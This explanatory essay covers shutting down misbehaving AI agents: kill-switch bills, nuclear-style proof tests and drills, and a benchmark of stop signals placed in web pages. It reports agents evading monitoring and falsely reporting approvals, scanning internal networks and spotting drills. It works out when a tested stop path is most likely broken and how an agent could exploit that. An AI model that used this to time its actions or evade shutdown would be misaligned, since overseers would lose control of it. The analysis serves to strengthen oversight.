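Lieu's definition of a covered incident is broad enough to make misuse by officials a serious concern. Zhang found severe evasions of monitoring in about 2% of coding sessions, and counted falsely reporting an approval among them. If the definition covers such acts, a large developer could have thousands of covered incidents a day, and an official who wanted to act against that company would always have grounds to do so.

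The secretary would have to consult two other officials but wouldn't need their agreement. Like the rule that one person can stop an agent, this allows a faster stop. But a night engineer who stops an agent by mistake costs the shop a night's sales, while a mistaken order against a popular model could interrupt millions of people and many hospitals. A state order to a company based in California could also interrupt users far outside the state.

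Lieu's bill contains safeguards. The action must be proportionate, the secretary must report each order to Congress, and a court can review it. Companies' nonpublic submissions would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, so the public would see less. Section 8 has a narrower trigger and requires written reasons, but no court could block a provisional order before the final one. The lawful activity of the federal government doesn't count as a catastrophic risk. That exemption could cause disputes, because Anthropic and the Pentagon have already clashed over limits on military use of Anthropic's models.

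Supporters reply that without this power, the decision would be left to companies that profit from keeping their systems on. Newsom compares this to "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". The California power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves, so a company could avoid an order by acting first. Lieu calls his bill "urgent, common sense legislation" (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). These are good arguments for having the power, but they don't justify such a loose definition of when the government may use it.

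Outside checks could limit both abuse and empty assurances if the checkers are independent. A staff member at METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The California recommendations therefore suggest that state officials might assign auditors instead of letting companies hire their own. Auditors who depended on the state for work might feel similar pressure to please state officials, but they would have less reason to approve a shutdown switch that doesn't work.

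Safety and protection from abuse conflict most over what should happen when the government does nothing. Under section 8, an order expires after 90 days unless the secretary renews it, so a government that wants to keep a rival's or a critic's model off has to justify the order again each time. But if officials are merely distracted, a dangerous model may restart unchecked. An order under Lieu's bill has no end date, so the model stays off if the government does nothing, as with a dead-man mechanism. That is the safer default for a dangerous system, but the bill has no procedure for deciding when a model may run again, and a company subject to a mistaken order would have to rely on the secretary or the courts to lift it.

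## Testing the procedure and deciding on a restart

A law can require a company to be able to shut down its AI system, but nobody knows whether the company can do it until someone tries. People can also misread the result. On 22 February 1983, a reactor at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey received an automatic signal to shut down, but both circuit breakers that should have carried it out failed to open. Operators shut the reactor down by hand, and because it had stopped, staff didn't realise that the automatic system had failed. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*, they restarted the plant, and the breakers failed again three days later.

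The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, sent a team on 26 February. The team's questions led the plant's owner to re-examine a computer printout that had recorded the first failure. The NRC fined the owner $850,000, its largest fine until then.

When an agent goes quiet, the engineer's order may have stopped it, but it may also have finished its task or moved elsewhere. A useful test for the online shop would therefore start with an alarm at three in the morning. The alarm has to wake the engineer, and she has to act on it in time. Every copy of the agent then has to stop, including rarely used ones like the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked in July. Finally, she needs to confirm that they stopped, using evidence the agent couldn't have altered, such as the cloud provider's list of running machines.

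### Talking it through, testing a part, stopping everything

| Test | What operators do | What it can reveal | What it leaves untested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table-top exercise | Talk through an invented incident | Missing phone numbers, unclear authority, disagreement about when to stop | Whether any of the equipment works |
| Partial test | Try one link, such as sending an alarm or revoking a spare password | A fault in that link | Whether the links work together |
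| Full stop | Cut off the real agent while it is working | Forgotten copies, automatic restarts, a fallback that fails | How the agent would react to a stop that it didn't take for a drill |

Table-top exercises are inexpensive and can cover events that nobody could stage. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to an AI crisis.

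In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had already argued that such preparation was lacking. They say loss of control occurs when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. The report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommends that governments track computing resources, consider mandatory incident reporting and protect whistleblowers. For developers, it recommends writing clear rules for escalating an alarm, training staff in them regularly, and preparing fast, flexible containment measures.

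The missing threshold mattered eleven months later, when OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents scanning the internal network and let the run continue. A table-top exercise based on such an alert might have exposed the disagreement beforehand. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it, so an exercise that begins with a confirmed emergency leaves out the hardest part, which is detecting the problem.

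Chemical plant engineers are familiar with the limits of partial tests. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that engineers can't test some parts without destroying them, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, and can't test others in the usual way while the plant is running. An AI company has a similar problem testing a power cut in a shared data centre, because a real test would cut off every other customer in the building.

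### How often to test

A stop path can break without anyone noticing, since nobody uses it on an ordinary day. Engineers call the periodic check for such hidden failures a proof test. Suppose that hidden failures occur at a rate of λ per year and that the time between tests is τ years. If the path works just after a test, the chance that it has broken t years later is roughly λt. This chance climbs steadily from 0 to λτ before the next test, so its average is

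average failure probability ≈ λτ/2

Lundteigen and Rausand note in their lecture slides *Calculation of PFD using RBD* (Norwegian University of Science and Technology) that the result is also the average share of time the safeguard is broken. With one hidden failure in ten years, λ is 0.1 per year. The path is then broken 0.1 × 1/2 = 5% of the time with yearly tests, and 0.1 × 1/12 × 1/2 ≈ 0.4% of the time with monthly tests.

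The shutdown procedure depends on the alarm, the engineer's access and the stop path all working, so it is less reliable than any one of them. If each fails at this rate, their chances of being broken roughly add together, and with yearly tests the procedure would be broken about 15% of the time.

The formula assumes that a test finds every failure and that someone repairs it at once. Suppose instead that a monthly partial test finds only 80% of failures, and a yearly full stop finds the rest. The path is broken about 1.3% of the time (0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 5%), mostly because of failures the monthly test misses. If the shop puts off the full stop for three years, the figure rises to about 3.3%.

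Spreading tests out also helps. If the shop tests two independent stop paths every New Year, both are broken 0.33% of the time, according to Lundteigen and Rausand's formula for two safeguards tested on the same day, (λτ)²/3. Testing them six months apart would lower this to 0.21%, because the second path would have been checked more recently when the first is most likely to have failed.

These averages assume that emergencies happen at random times. An agent that knows the test dates could act just before the next one, when the chance that a yearly tested path has failed is 10% instead of the average 5%. If it can find out whether the path works, it can wait for a failure, and the chance of at least one over ten years is 63%. Such a failure lasts six months on average under yearly tests but about two weeks under monthly tests, which leaves the agent much less time to exploit it. Testing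 on a random day each month makes the date harder to predict and only increases the share of time the path is broken from 0.42% to 0.49%.

### Drills that give themselves away

On 26 June 2003, guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee beat all four mock attacks in a test. The site's manager was suspicious because computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two. The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions, but the inspectors called the results "tainted".

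Several current and former guards told the inspectors that such leaks went back to the mid-1980s and that guards sometimes knew in advance which building and wall the attackers would choose. The inspectors found the accounts credible but had no documents to support them, and two employees accused of involvement denied it.

An agent that finds a shutdown drill in the staff calendar has the same advantage as the two guards. An agent can also recognise a drill from its circumstances, and current models often suspect tests. If it then complies, operators learn how it behaves when it expects to be watched. A drill is therefore a better test of the machinery and staff than of the system's reaction, because the agent's beliefs don't affect things like whether the cloud provider answers the phone at night.

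A failed drill is more informative than a passed one. Lyman (2026) reports in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* that by 1998, mock attackers had managed to simulate a meltdown at 27 of the 57 American nuclear plants tested, although the plants' owners had strengthened security beforehand. Guards who lose to an attack they have prepared for would probably lose to a surprise attack too. Likewise, operators have strong reason to worry about an agent that interferes with an obvious drill, even though it may have taken the drill for a game.

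Operators can't always keep a drill secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* explains that the agency tells nuclear plants about its mock attacks in advance, partly for safety and partly because a second group of guards has to protect the plant during the exercise. An AI company that stops a hospital's dispatch system for a drill would have to warn the hospital for the same reasons, but it could keep the warning off any channel the system can read.

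Who judges the drill matters as much as who knows about it. In August 2007, the US Air Force moved nuclear weapons between two bases without authorisation. Inspectors had not questioned the lax custody practices behind the mistake during routine inspections. Over the following months, Air Force inspectors gave nuclear units a pass in 20 of 21 inspections, while a team from a separate Defense Department agency judged five of the units unsatisfactory, according to the Defense Science Board's *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008). Only the Air Force's verdict counted towards a unit's rating. Minot, the base the weapons had left, has also passed its first inspection without notice, Arellano reports in *5BW completes NSI with satisfactory rating*.

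Civilian nuclear plants are gaining more control over their own security tests. In April 2026, the NRC decided to stop running mock attacks itself and instead observe exercises run by plant operators. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*, its security inspections will keep their basic goals with about half the resources. Lyman, a longstanding critic, objects that operators could bias such exercises in their own favour, and notes that 5 to 10% of plants still fail each year. The Y-12 case supports his objection, because the guards' employer had helped plan the test.

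### When staff don't know that it is a drill

Surprise drills have their own dangers. At 8:05 a.m. on 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency started an unannounced missile drill during a shift change, chosen because responding would be difficult then. The incoming supervisor had misunderstood who the drill was for and wasn't in position to oversee it. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) reports these preliminary findings by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting.

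The recorded message began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it said "this is not a drill". One of the three officers on duty, who later wrote that he had heard only that sentence, sent a real alert to phones, radios and televisions across the state. The software used the same screen and the same confirmation question for tests and real alerts, and nobody else had to approve the alert.

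When Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile alert, its director told the governor within two minutes that the alert was false, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same channels. It had practised sending alerts for months but had no procedure for withdrawing one. Afterwards, it required that two officers validate every alert, that supervisors get advance notice of drills, and that a correction be ready to send. The FCC's final report advised agencies not to use the phrase "this is not a drill" in drills, according to the Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018).

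Mistaking a real alarm for a drill would harm the shop more than the reverse, because the engineer would go back to sleep. If she treats every alarm as real until a supervisor confirms otherwise, the worst result of a drill is usually a short, unnecessary stop. The supervisor therefore has to know about the drill and be awake for it.

### Can outsiders stop an agent they don't run?

Unlike an agent's operators, its victims usually can't rehearse stopping it. In July, Hugging Face could lock OpenAI's agents out of its servers but could not end their runs. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) presents KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures whether outsiders can halt an agent through what it reads, which is the only thing they control.

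The agents browsed copies of websites and tried to carry out 550 harmful requests, such as gathering personal data. The second page each agent visited contained a stop signal, text meant to make the agent halt. Lee and colleagues tried four signals on ordinary text-based agents, agents that also process images, agents told to ignore such signals, and agents built on a model without its safety training. They also ran 250 harmless tasks to see whether the signals disturb agents that are doing nothing wrong.

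| Stop signal | Harmful runs halted, on average | Harmless tasks completed (GPT-5.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Text chosen by an automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Computer-optimised string of characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The halt rates exclude runs in which the agent refused the request before it reached the signal, and they vary widely. The best signal halted 98% of the remaining runs for image-processing agents built on Grok 4.3, but only about 16% for agents instructed to ignore it. Averaged over all the signals, the rate was 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Google's Gemma 4. The legal warning halted almost none of the agents without safety training.

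Real halting rates would probably be lower, because the benchmark guarantees that the agent sees the signal, while an ordinary agent might skip the page or cut the text. Lee and colleagues tested only web agents, ran each combination once, and measured whether agents halted, not whether halting prevented the harm. They used only one model for the harmless tasks.

The method halts fewer than half of the agents on average, and far fewer of those prepared for it. It therefore fails Kerckhoffs's test and can't replace a stop path that works without the agent's compliance. It also can't yet distinguish a thief's agent from a customer's, so a shop that put the best of these signals on every page would turn away most of the agents that people send to buy things. Lee and colleagues suggest placing signals only where harm is concentrated, such as on payment pages and bulk downloads.

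### Before the system runs again

After a stop, everyone who depends on the system wants it back, but the engineer should first copy the disks, the logs and the agent's saved state to storage that the agent's passwords never gave access to. If she instead wiped the servers and installed a fresh copy of the agent, she could reopen the shop by morning, but she would destroy the best evidence of what happened. She also has to account for every copy of the agent and every task it has scheduled or handed to other programs, because a copy still running could interfere with the investigation.

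The next step is to find the cause. After Salem, NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) asked plants to show that, before restarting from an unplanned shutdown, they could fully understand why it happened and how the safety equipment responded. The Salem staff had missed the equipment's response. The breakers had failed through wear, which the NRC traced to improper maintenance. At the shop, the staff need to find out why the alarm took forty minutes to reach the engineer, as well as patch the leak.

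How long the stop should last depends on the cause. The circuit-breakers Gruetzemacher recommends for accidental failures allow a quick reset, unlike his measures against an adversarial system. Operators may not know in the first hours which of the two they are dealing with. At the Saudi plant, staff blamed the first shutdown on a mechanical fault, and the Triton intruders had two more months in the network. The engineer should assume the system is adversarial until she has an explanation that fits both the agent's log and the cloud provider's records.

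Every stop path needs a test before the restart, especially any that failed or that nobody used. If one is broken and the repair takes a month, the shop might be tempted to run the agent in the meantime. If a path has one hidden failure in ten years, running the agent during each month-long repair would leave the path unavailable for an extra 0.8% of the time. That is about twice the time lost to hidden failures before monthly tests find them. A second path makes it safer to run the agent during the repair, provided that this path stays in service. In an example with two safety devices and month-long repairs, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that disconnecting both during a repair causes about forty times as much unprotected time as isolating only the broken one.

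The last step is approval, which shouldn't come only from people who want the system back. Salem's owner made the first restart decision itself. After the second failure, the NRC did its own evaluation before the reactor could run again, according to NRC's *Issue 75*. The shop has no regulator, but one of the two people who approve its restart could come from an outside security firm whose fee doesn't depend on the decision. That person should work from the preserved evidence, not the agent's summary of it, and should be able to refuse a restart even in December.
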